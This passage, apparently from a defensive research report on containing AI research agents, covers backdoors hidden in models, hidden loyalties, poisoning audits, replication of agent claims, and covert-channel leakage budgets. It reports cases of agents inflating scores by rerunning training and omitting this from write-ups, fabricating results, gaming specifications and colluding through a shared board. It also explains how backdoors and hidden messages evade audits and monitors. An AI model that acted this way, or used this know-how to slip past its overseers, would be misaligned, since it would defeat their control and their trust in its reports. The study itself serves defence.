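Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether fine details of its input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. A tester who found any input on which the altered and original models disagreed would have forged a signature. This construction can put a backdoor in any classifier, but the proof covers only testers who send inputs and observe the answers. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the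 signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that such a backdoor can persist through further training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights.

Their second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. A dishonest trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling that distribution from an honest one would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain well-studied lattice problems are hard. They prove a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

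In the second construction, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Operators can prevent this by supplying the numbers and verifying that the training followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that this works when the outside party provides only computing power, and is much harder when it provides expertise. A contained agent provides expertise, since it may have designed the training method.

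Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that training data hides a backdoor less well than weights or random numbers do. If the secret rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels on examples, and the model learns it, then the training procedure is itself a method for learning the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so the attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

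The result does not show where defenders could get examples of an unknown trigger. It also does not cover training inputs that the attacker has optimized using the secret rule, which an agent that writes its own dataset could produce. But it does support replacing the agent's weights and random numbers, because those are where cryptographic hiding is known to work.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

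An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing one to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs. Their security definition is a form of canonicalization. Whatever model the attacker supplies, the sanitized model must be essentially the same as one drawn from a set of clean models that the defender specified independently.

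The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. For example, a program might add two numbers modulo n but give wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. A user who doesn't know which inputs are bad can still add x and y by picking a random number u, having the program compute x + u and y − u, and then having it add the results. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time. Taking the most common answer from 101 attempts reduces the chance of error to about 1 percent or less.

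For models, the method depends on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues cover three classes:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The defender can extract the important terms from the suspect model, re-estimate their sizes from clean data and build an entirely new model.
- **Nearly linear functions.** To get a clean answer for one input, the defender queries the suspect model at two random points on a straight line through that input and extends the line. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few malicious answers.
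- **Nearly polynomial functions.** A similar method works with curves, but errors can grow quickly with the number of inputs and the degree of the polynomial.

Global mitigation builds a whole clean model, while local mitigation produces one clean answer at a time. Both have to take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could just train one.

Neither paper settles what is possible for large language models. The 2022 proof that a backdoor can be hidden from full inspection covers only much simpler models. The 2024 methods require correct answers to nearly follow a simple function, and nobody has shown that good answers to open-ended questions do. Operators should therefore not take a clean test result as proof of safety, and they have no proven way to remove a backdoor from a language model.

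### Hidden loyalties and the next model

A hidden loyalty is a model's disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to behave normally. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes loyalties that are always active from those that a password activates. A loyalty without a password can be harder to define than a backdoor, because the model uses its own judgement about when and how to help.

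The danger is greatest when an automated researcher trains its own successor. In Forethought's scenario, AI systems do nearly all AI research, and a secretly loyal model tampers with development so that later models share its loyalty. Eventually all of the company's most capable systems are secretly loyal and could help someone seize power. The attacker could be a foreign state, an employee, a misaligned AI or some combination. Forethought calls its analysis a rough note, and expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research.

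In January 2026, Forethought believed that audits based only on a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty. In May, Lamerton and Roger (2026) reported evidence against this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, for loyalties that a model acts on only in narrow circumstances. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70 percent of suitable conversations and almost never otherwise.

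Auditors who did not know which politician a model was secretly loyal to failed to detect the loyalty with any of five techniques, even when they knew what activated it. Auditors who knew the politician's name succeeded in at most 17 percent of attempts. The models were fairly small and the audits were standard, so better methods may detect more. But operators do not usually know whom a hidden loyalty would favour.

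Inspecting the training data worked better. A language model that rated samples for concern identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, although its precision fell as that share shrank. This supports Forethought's recommendation to keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. In a sealed environment, trusted software can record each example before the training program receives it. Forethought also advises extra caution with data generated midway through training, since an attacker with access to the partly trained model could tailor innocent-looking examples to it.

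Operators also have to make sure nobody replaces the audited model with another. They can compute a cryptographic hash of the final file and check it whenever someone exports or loads the model.

### Is retraining the only clean export?

Retraining replaces the agent's checkpoint with one that the operators train themselves from sanitized code and data, using their own random seeds. This removes everything that the agent could have written directly into the weights, but any influence it still has on the code or data after sanitization can affect the new checkpoint.

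In the running example, rewriting the code from a description left 3 bits in the update rule. If the agent also chooses among 16 equally good mixtures of public data, that choice adds 4 bits. The retrained checkpoint can then carry at most 7 bits of hidden message, if the operators control everything else and run the training once.

A low bit count does not make the model's behaviour safe. As with rewritten code, flaws in the method remain, and retraining on data the agent wrote could reintroduce a backdoor or a loyalty. Very little data may be enough. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which around 250 poisoned documents implanted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Retraining on public data that predates the agent is much safer than using data the agent wrote, although other people could have poisoned the public data too.

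The computation needed for training depends mainly on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the data, and a typical amount of data is 20 words or fragments per parameter. The new method reduces the computation by a fifth, so the billion-parameter model needs about 10²⁰ operations. A processor that performs 400 trillion per second would finish in about three days. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 4,900 times as many operations, which would take 1,000 such processors about two weeks.

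Operators can often avoid doing the full-size run twice by sanitizing the whole recipe beforehand, as with the training script. The agent experiments only with small models, and trusted software carries out the full-size run. The operators still have to repeat that run if the recipe fails. This approach is harder when the agent has to adjust the training while it is running, because each intervention gives the agent another choice.

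Retraining is therefore not the only clean export. Distillation also removes data from the agent's weights, and with clean prompts it can block many backdoors. It is useful when the original recipe is too expensive to repeat or depends on data that cannot leave. Retraining, however, preserves the method's full accuracy without copying the suspect model's answers.

Some recipients need only a model's answers, such as a chemist who wants 1,000 candidate molecules ranked or a doctor who wants scans sorted into four categories. The operators can run the model inside containment and export the answers without the weights. The labels for 1,000 scans can carry at most 2,000 bits, compared with 16 billion in even the small checkpoint. People can also check important answers before acting on them.

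Exporting only the model's answers does not remove a backdoor, and a confederate who can submit inputs might be able to trigger it. Operators should therefore restrict who can send inputs and in what form. Answers are also not enough for researchers who want to study the model's internal workings or train it further. In the running example, though, most recipients want the training method and can use the sanitized script to train their own model without receiving the agent's checkpoint.

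## Replicating claims in a trusted environment

Recipients who train a model with the sanitized script rely on the agent's claim that the method works, and a sanitizer that only rewrites artifacts does not test that claim.

Operators can instead have the agent's claims replicated in a second environment that they trust. Only a claim and a short recipe leave the agent's environment, and they go only to the trusted one, where a team of people or a trusted model tests the claim from scratch. If the claim replicates, the operators release the new measurements and write-up, while the agent's paper, code and results stay in its environment.

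Replication also limits hidden messages because, as with a program rewritten from a description, the published study can contain no more bits from the agent than the claim and recipe do. Operators can keep that number low by giving claims a fixed form, such as "this method reduces the computation needed to reach a given accuracy". They then publish their own estimate of the saving instead of the agent's figure of, say, 20 percent.

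### Three ways to repeat a result

The trusted team can rerun the agent's code with new random seeds, or rebuild the experiment with code that a trusted author has written from a description. It can also test the claim with a different experiment that should give the same answer if the claim is true. For the new training method, this could mean switching to another type of model and comparing accuracy at several levels of computation, without using the agent's benchmarks.

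| Problem in the agent's work | Rerun the code | Rebuild the experiment | Use another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Data hidden in the digits of results | Removed if trusted software calculates the scores | Removed | Removed |
| A bug or trick in the code | Missed | Usually caught | Usually caught |
| A test that favours the method | Missed | Missed if the new version copies the test | Usually caught |
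| A true claim chosen to carry a message | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Rerunning the agent's code takes the least effort, but the code is untrusted, so the team needs its own sandbox to run it in. A rerun also reproduces any trick in the code. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents had to cut the time needed to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy. The best agent also gamed the specification by meeting the letter of the task but not its purpose, and rerunning its code would give the same impressive time.

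### How far to trust an agent's write-up

Some agents make up results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Chen and colleagues found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80 percent of the tasks they gave coding agents. Newer agents can mislead in subtler ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one it had never seen. When they struggled, both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance made their methods look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Fable's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human technique's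 gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for its slower training.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail but omitted that they were unhelpful, already known or both. Checking each sentence for accuracy might therefore have found nothing wrong, but a few fresh runs would have exposed the problem.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 each for model use. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result.

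The problem was in the agents' conclusions. One agent tried a handful of ways to detect a change in a model's input data, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal of that kind would work. Rerunning its experiments would probably have confirmed the numbers without exposing the faulty conclusion. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but the case shows why operators should not assume a claim has been replicated just because its numbers can be reproduced.

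Peer review is a poor substitute for new experiments. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Testing the 20 percent claim

In the running example, the trusted team writes down its procedure before training anything. It will train models in pairs, one with the standard method and one with the new method, using new seeds and text the agent has never seen. Each run continues until the model reaches the usual accuracy on a test set that is also new to the agent. Trusted software counts the computation each run uses, and the difference within each pair gives one measurement of how much computation the new method saves.

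Suppose that chance makes these measurements vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The team accepts the claim if the average saving over n pairs is at least 10 percent, halfway between no saving and the agent's figure. The average has a standard error of 10/√n points, so a useless method passes with probability

1 − Φ(√n)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed measurement falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. By symmetry, a method that really saves 20 percent fails just as often. The last column of the table uses the earlier estimate that a processor needs about three days to train the billion-parameter model.

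| Pairs of runs | Chance that a useless method passes | Chance that at least one of 30 useless methods passes | Processor-days per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 99% | 6 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 50% | 25 |
| 9 | 0.13% | 4% | 56 |
| 16 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 100 |

Nine pairs would occupy eight processors for a week. The middle column matters if the agent can submit many claims or resubmit a failed one with small changes. In that case, the team should require more runs or limit the number of attempts.

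By the same arithmetic, an agent could easily arrive at a false claim. If it ran 20 pairs with a useless method and reported only the best, the reported saving would average about 19 percent. The trusted team avoids this by deciding on the number of pairs beforehand and counting all of them.

Passing the test is good evidence that the method saves something, but not of exactly how much. A method whose true saving is 10 percent would pass half the time, no matter how many runs the team did. The team should therefore publish its estimate with the standard error, which is 3.3 points for nine pairs.

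### Failures that come from the replicator

A true claim may also fail to replicate because the trusted team makes a mistake, as the 15 percent success rate in Salunkhe and colleagues' tests suggests. Knowing a method in advance does not guarantee success either. Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably seen the human technique in training, and none fully matched its results. Fable 5.1 began to implement the technique but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

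The next table shows how much this matters if half of the agent's claims are true and 2.3 percent of false claims pass.

| True claims that the team can replicate | Passed claims that are true | Failed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 87% | 47% |
| 50% | 96% | 34% |
| 80% | 97% | 17% |

When the team is as weak as the one in the first row, a failed replication is almost no evidence against the claim. A successful replication is still good evidence for it, so the filter remains fairly safe, but it discards most of the agent's true findings.

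Operators can test the team by giving it a method whose benefit is already known. Muon is a suitable choice. It was developed in 2024 during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and according to *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, it cut the training time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. If the team cannot detect that saving under similar conditions, operators should not count a failed replication as evidence against the agent.

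### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs suit this filter best because checking them doesn't require repeating experiments. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on the author's motives or the proof's length.

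On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

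1. The statement was correct. It came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiled. Dozens of people did this and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proved that statement and not a similar one, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof was valid, according to several checkers in different programming languages.

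Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that one of these checkers took only 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

Lean's reference manual describes a procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources, such as unaligned AI. Someone writes the statement to be proved in a trusted environment, and a tool called comparator builds the proof in a sandbox. Comparator then converts the proof to inert data and checks it outside the sandbox, where no code hidden in the proof can interfere. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a proof that passes is of the right statement, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by the kernel. This assumes that the proof doesn't exploit a flaw in the sandbox or the kernel. Lean's release notes of July 2026 describe a kernel bug, since fixed, that could let a false proof through even with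 comparator, so operators should use several checkers. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

The operators of a contained agent can write the theorem themselves, check the agent's proof inside the trusted environment, and release only the theorem and the verdict. The agent then controls only whether a valid proof appears, which conveys at most one bit. If the operators also released the proof, and each line allowed one two-way choice, 17 million lines could carry about two megabytes.

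Much of a machine-written proof is also unnecessary. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives a milder example, in which a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Shortening helps, but if the agent does it, one two-way choice per line still leaves 76,000 choices, which is far too many.

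### What the public loses without the proof

If operators withhold the proof, outsiders have to take their word that it passed, whereas anyone with a big enough computer could check Alpöge's proof. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that something is true without revealing why, could in principle restore some of that independent checking, though it would probably take a great deal of computation for a proof of this size.

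The greater loss is the ideas, because mathematicians can learn from a theorem what is true but not which techniques might solve the next problem. Understanding takes time even with the whole text. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Without the text, people outside cannot begin that work. Operators could have a trusted model explain the main ideas in a short paper, but this would let through the free choices that survive a paraphrase.

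A theorem is still useful without its proof. Other mathematicians can build on it, and those who want to find their own proof know that one exists. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that when Claude put a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to do the same, said the result revealed nothing about mathematics. If nobody had proved a theorem before, learning that it has been proved tells mathematicians something new, even if they can't see the proof.

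### Why a person must read the statement

The kernel can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A short, natural-looking version in Lean uses "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

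People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the false version. The opposite mistake, a faulty definition that makes a theorem trivially true, is more dangerous because an agent can supply a valid proof and every checker will accept it.

Some statements are too long to read quickly. Buzzard reports that an AI-generated version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Confusion can also arise unintentionally. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

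Long definitions also give the agent room to encode a message, about 5,600 bits in this case at one bit per line. Operators should therefore prefer theorems they can state with Mathlib definitions. If the agent needs new definitions, a person should write them.

### Selection among true findings

Even when a trusted team replicates an agent's claims, the agent still chooses which true findings to submit. Like its choice of benchmarks, this choice can carry a message, but it can also steer research without an accomplice. Suppose the agent has found three equally efficient training methods, one of which makes models harder to monitor. If it reports only that one, the trusted team will confirm the claim, and developers may adopt the method without knowing about the alternatives.

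Operators can remove much of this choice by fixing the questions in advance. Anthropic did this in an experiment on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The company specified the score, which was the share of the ability lost to weak supervision that a method recovered on held-out test questions. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23 percent. Nine agents recovered 97 percent within five days, using 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000.

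Even when operators fix the question, the agent can choose among methods or fail on purpose. If operators publish which of 20 questions it has solved, it could send up to 20 bits by solving some and not others. Operators can make deliberate failure harder to hide by having trusted software record every experiment. The record would also show findings that the agent made but did not report, such as the two other training methods. The record matters more for open-ended work, where operators cannot fix the questions.

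Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that claims about a model's abilities are much easier to measure than claims about its safety, such as that it does not deceive. Operators who release only what they can replicate would therefore release more claims about ability than about safety. To offset this, they could set aside expert time for important claims that have no simple score.

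### Real effects from unclean recipes

A successful replication confirms the effect but does not show that the recipe is safe. The recipe could still contain a message hidden in its constants, a backdoor in its code, or a flaw that appears only on rare inputs.

Operators should therefore sanitize the recipe before they replicate it, so that the result applies to what they will release. They should also test for problems the claim does not mention, for instance by comparing how models trained with each method handle unusual inputs. Such tests will not find a failure that only the agent knows how to provoke.

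### Expensive experiments and random audits

Testing a discovery usually takes less computation than making it. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 hours on H100 processors to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. The agent raised the average score from 58.8 to 62.8 percent. A team can check that claim without repeating the search by training a few models on the winning mixture and a few on the old one. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts by AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, and some attempts occupied eight processors for eight days. Confirming the best method would take a small part of that computation.

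The saving disappears when the claim is about model size. If the claim is that the new training method works at 70 billion parameters, nine pairs of runs would occupy 1,000 processors for about nine months. The team can test several smaller sizes and extrapolate, but some methods stop helping as models grow.

When operators cannot replicate every claim, they can audit a random sample. They wait until the agent has submitted a full batch, choose claims from it at random, and release nothing until the audits are complete. If any audited claim fails, they hold back the whole batch. The table covers a batch of 20 claims in which operators audit five, assuming that an audit always exposes a false claim.

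| False claims among the 20 | Chance that the audit catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 8 | 95% |

Random audits are effective against an agent that exaggerates routinely, as the models in Epoch AI's experiment did, but weak against one that lies only once, about something important. Operators should therefore always replicate the claims that could do the most harm if false, and replicate a random sample of the rest. Claims left out of the sample still need the treatments for text, code and data, and recipients should know that nobody has replicated them.

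Auditors may also become careless. Lermen notes that people who supervise a reliable automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few good results. Operators can guard against this by fixing the audit rate in advance and occasionally inserting a claim they know to be false. They also need to cap the number of export requests. By Lermen's estimate, 10,000 agents would write about ten thousand times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read, but the trusted team only has to test what the agents ask to export.

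## Adding up leakage across many artifacts

Even if a sanitizer leaves only 50 hidden bits in each paper, about six characters of text, an agent can spread a longer message over many papers, and a confederate who collects them can put it back together. Operators therefore have to limit the total hidden information across a series of exports, as well as the amount in each artifact.

### How capacities add

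Suppose the sanitizer treats every artifact separately, so that its treatment of one never depends on another. Information theorists call such a channel memoryless. If its capacity is C bits per artifact, n artifacts can carry at most nC bits:

I(M; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ nC

Here M is the agent's hidden message and Y₁ to Yₙ are the sanitized copies. The limit holds even if the agent sees each copy before it writes the next artifact, because feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, as Claude Shannon proved in 1956. He had already shown that long, well-coded messages can approach the limit with very few errors, so operators should expect a capable agent to leak nearly as much as the limit allows.

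A message can get through even if operators stop some of the artifacts carrying it. In the simplest case, the agent splits the message into two halves and adds a third part that records, position by position, whether the bits of the two halves match. A confederate who receives any two of the three parts can work out the missing one. Similar codes can spread a message over ten artifacts so that any six are enough. If operators reject one artifact in five at random, a message that needs all six of its artifacts gets through only 26 percent of the time, while one that needs any six of its ten gets through 97 percent of the time. Rejecting artifacts at this rate reduces the agent's capacity by only a fifth.

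If a laboratory exports 200 artifacts a week with 50 residual bits in each, 10,000 hidden bits can leave every week.

| Secret | Size in bits | Artifacts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | Under an hour |
| Encryption key | 256 | 6 | 5 hours |
| Page of text, compressed | 6,000 | 120 | 4 days |
| Checkpoint from the running example | 16 billion | 320 million | 31,000 years |
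| Terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 160 billion | 15 million years |

A limit on total leakage therefore protects large secrets very well but does little to protect short ones. Stopping the agent after five artifacts would not protect the 256-bit key, because a confederate who had 250 of the bits could find the other six by trying all 64 combinations.

### Stealing model weights

A thief may not need the full terabyte. Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* estimates that compression designed for theft could shrink a model's weights up to 16-fold with little loss. In the example above, the theft would still take about a million years.

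Model weights are so large that operators may be able to protect them without estimating hidden capacity. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total data that leaves a company's inference servers. The cap might be low enough to keep the weights in, even if an attacker fully controlled the servers, and still high enough for normal service. The laboratory's 200 papers a week, at 36 kilobytes each, total 7.2 megabytes. Even if every byte were stolen data, leaking a terabyte of weights would take nearly 2,700 years. Exporting one unsanitized two-gigabyte checkpoint a week would shorten this to less than ten years, so checkpoints need a much stricter limit than papers.

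A busy chat service sends out far more text than a laboratory. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken over such a service's inference server and hides the weights in replies to users. Their defence relies on the way a language model produces text. The program picks each token (a word or word fragment) with the help of random numbers, and those numbers all follow from a seed. Anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get nearly the same reply, so a trusted computer can check whether the server altered it:

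1. A secure log records every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of the log and runs the same model on it. The attacker must not be able to predict the sample, or it could hide data only in replies that nobody will check.
3. At each position in a reply, the trusted server estimates how likely an honest run was to produce that token.
4. Security staff investigate replies with too many unlikely tokens.

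Honest runs can still differ slightly because computers round sums differently under different loads. In the researchers' experiments, this made the next token uncertain at only about 2 percent of positions. To avoid detection, an attacker must choose among the tokens the trusted server would accept. If the server would accept A tokens at a position, that position can carry at most log₂ A bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity without detection, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The delay gives staff time to notice the break-in by other means, and a model that takes years to steal may no longer be worth having. Checking a reply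 also takes less compute than generating it, because a model can process a finished reply in a single pass.

The same reduction does little to protect a short secret. If two tokens are acceptable at 2 percent of positions, a 500-token reply can carry about ten bits, so 26 replies are enough to leak a 256-bit key. An attacker might also find prompts that produce more positions with two acceptable tokens.

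For a contained agent, this check would complement sanitizing. It would catch an agent that had taken over the inference server and was tampering with the choice of tokens, as the undetectable hiding schemes described earlier require. But it would not catch a model that puts a message in its text without such tampering, because an honest rerun would reproduce the message.

### Two answers of five bits each

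*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) contains an early warning about combining safe outputs. An oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle wants to escape and at least one possible answer would manipulate people into releasing it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators have good reason to consider safe.

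Suppose the operators are confident that no five-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the other five. They would consider each half safe, but nobody has established that every combination of two halves is safe.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if people can check the first oracle's half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they question the second. Each oracle then does best by answering correctly. If nobody can judge the first half without the second, both oracles may do better by each supplying half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that optimizes its rewards over many questions poses the same problem, so the design also requires a system that optimizes only the reward for its next answer.

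This condition removes the oracles' motive to cooperate but not their ability to, since they still output ten bits. Operators of a contained agent would have to know what the agent cares about, which is much harder to determine than how many bits it can send. Research also seldom divides into parts that someone can check one at a time. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof checker can verify each lemma before the agent starts the next.

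### Keeping a ledger

A leakage budget limits the total residual capacity allowed over a period or a project, and a ledger records the running total. Before each release, trusted software adds the artifact's residual capacity to that total. If the new total would exceed the budget, the artifact stays inside.

Older rules limited how fast data could leak, not how much could leak in total. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains the Defense Department's guidelines for computers that handle classified data. Developers could ignore hidden channels slower than 0.1 bits per second. They were to eliminate faster ones where possible, slow the rest to at most 1 bit per second, and audit any that still exceeded 0.1 bits per second.

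The National Computer Security Center acknowledged that no specific policy justified these figures, and recommended setting limits according to the secret at risk. In its example of a system with 10,000 classified satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak only 18 images in an hour, which the Center considered negligible. But if a system generates 64-bit keys that stay valid for eight hours, a channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak each key in under 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that case.

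The laboratory's 10,000 bits a week average 0.017 bits per second. The 1993 guidelines would have let developers ignore a channel that slow, although it can leak a modern cryptographic key in five hours.

The monitor in Metere's *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* keeps a separate, refilling budget of bits for each destination. Base64 is a common way to write binary data as text, and the monitor's scanner counts n characters of it as 6n bits. When a destination's budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination until the budget refills. If the budget starts at 1,000 bits and gains 100 a week, the agent can send at most 6,200 bits to that destination in the first year.

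A leakage budget that refills suits a chat agent that has to keep working indefinitely, but it limits only the rate of leakage, so a patient agent can eventually send a message of any length. For secrets that stay valuable for years, operators should also set a fixed limit on total leakage.

### Worst cases and averages

For each artifact, the ledger should record the most bits it could carry, not the average for similar artifacts. Suppose the laboratory's papers average 50 residual bits, but those with many optional remarks allow 300. An agent that knows this can write only papers with many optional remarks and send 60,000 bits a week while the ledger records 10,000. Test results shouldn't be used either, because they give only a lower bound on what an artifact can carry.

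Under differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting the people in a dataset, the total privacy loss from many releases can grow more slowly than the sum of the individual losses. A release meets the standard with privacy loss ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most eᵋ. In the worst case the losses add up, so 200 releases with ε = 0.01 have a total loss of at most 2. If statisticians accept a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit, they can lower it to about 0.76, because each release contains random noise and usually reveals much less than its maximum, and many small random losses rarely all add in the same direction.

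This reduction does not apply to a contained agent. It comes from the noise that a trusted program adds, and residual capacity already accounts for the sanitizer's noise. With good encoding, the agent can use nearly the full capacity of every artifact, so the total leakage can approach the sum of their residual capacities.

### Which exports share a budget

One budget has to cover all exports that could carry parts of the same message. Otherwise, an operator who gives each of 100 copies of an agent a budget of 100 bits has allowed 10,000 bits in total. The copies have the same weights, so they may settle on the same plan without communicating. Separate budgets are also unsafe for unrelated models if they can find a way to cooperate. In the OpenAI incident, agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated once they found a shared message board.

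Erasing an agent's memory after each project does not necessarily reset the leakage total. If the next copy has access to the same secret, it can send another part of it, and labelling the parts takes only a few bits. Resets do help with secrets that the agent saw only once, because later copies cannot send the rest of a secret they never saw, but operators also have to delete the secret from any files and logs that those copies can read.

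Projects with the same reader should share one leakage budget, because that reader can combine their outputs. Anyone can read public exports, so they all need to share a budget. Separate budgets for each destination, as in Metere's monitor, are safe only if the recipients do not pool what they receive. If an agent publishes in ten journals and each has its own budget, an accomplice with access to all ten can collect ten times as much as a single budget allows.

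Rinberg and colleagues faced a similar question about how to combine suspicion scores from many tokens. An attacker could spread a theft over all of one user's replies, the first token of many users' replies, or everything that one processor generates. They concluded that no single way of grouping tokens is right for every attack and left the choice to each company's security team. A laboratory has far fewer exports to track than a company has tokens, so it can set one overall leakage budget for everything that leaves, with smaller limits for individual projects.

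### When a few bits are enough

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, defined capacity as a channel's long-run rate and showed that even a channel with zero capacity can leak a short secret. They described a channel that sends its first bit in one unit of time, the second in two and the third in four, doubling each time. Its capacity is zero because it keeps slowing down, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. Another channel sends 100 bits at once and only noise afterwards, so its capacity is also zero.

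They therefore proposed a "small message criterion", which considers, among other things, how long a message a channel can deliver and how accurately. Their examples are a strong argument against relying on rates, but a ledger of total bits would show both leaks.

Schroeder de Witt's point that a few well-chosen bits can do the harm is a harder problem for ledgers. To rule this out by limiting capacity alone, operators would have to keep the total for the whole series below the confederate's uncertainty about the most damaging fact. That uncertainty is one bit for a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and only 0.08 bits if the confederate is already 99 percent sure of the answer. No useful series of exports is likely to stay below that. Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit the harm a hidden message can do, because they cannot count on stopping it.

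For many short secrets, operators can do this by controlling what the agent knows. An agent that has never had access to patient records cannot reveal a diagnosis from them. Operators can also make secrets expire before they get out. If the laboratory changes its passwords daily and holds each artifact for a week before release, any password hidden in an artifact will be useless by then.

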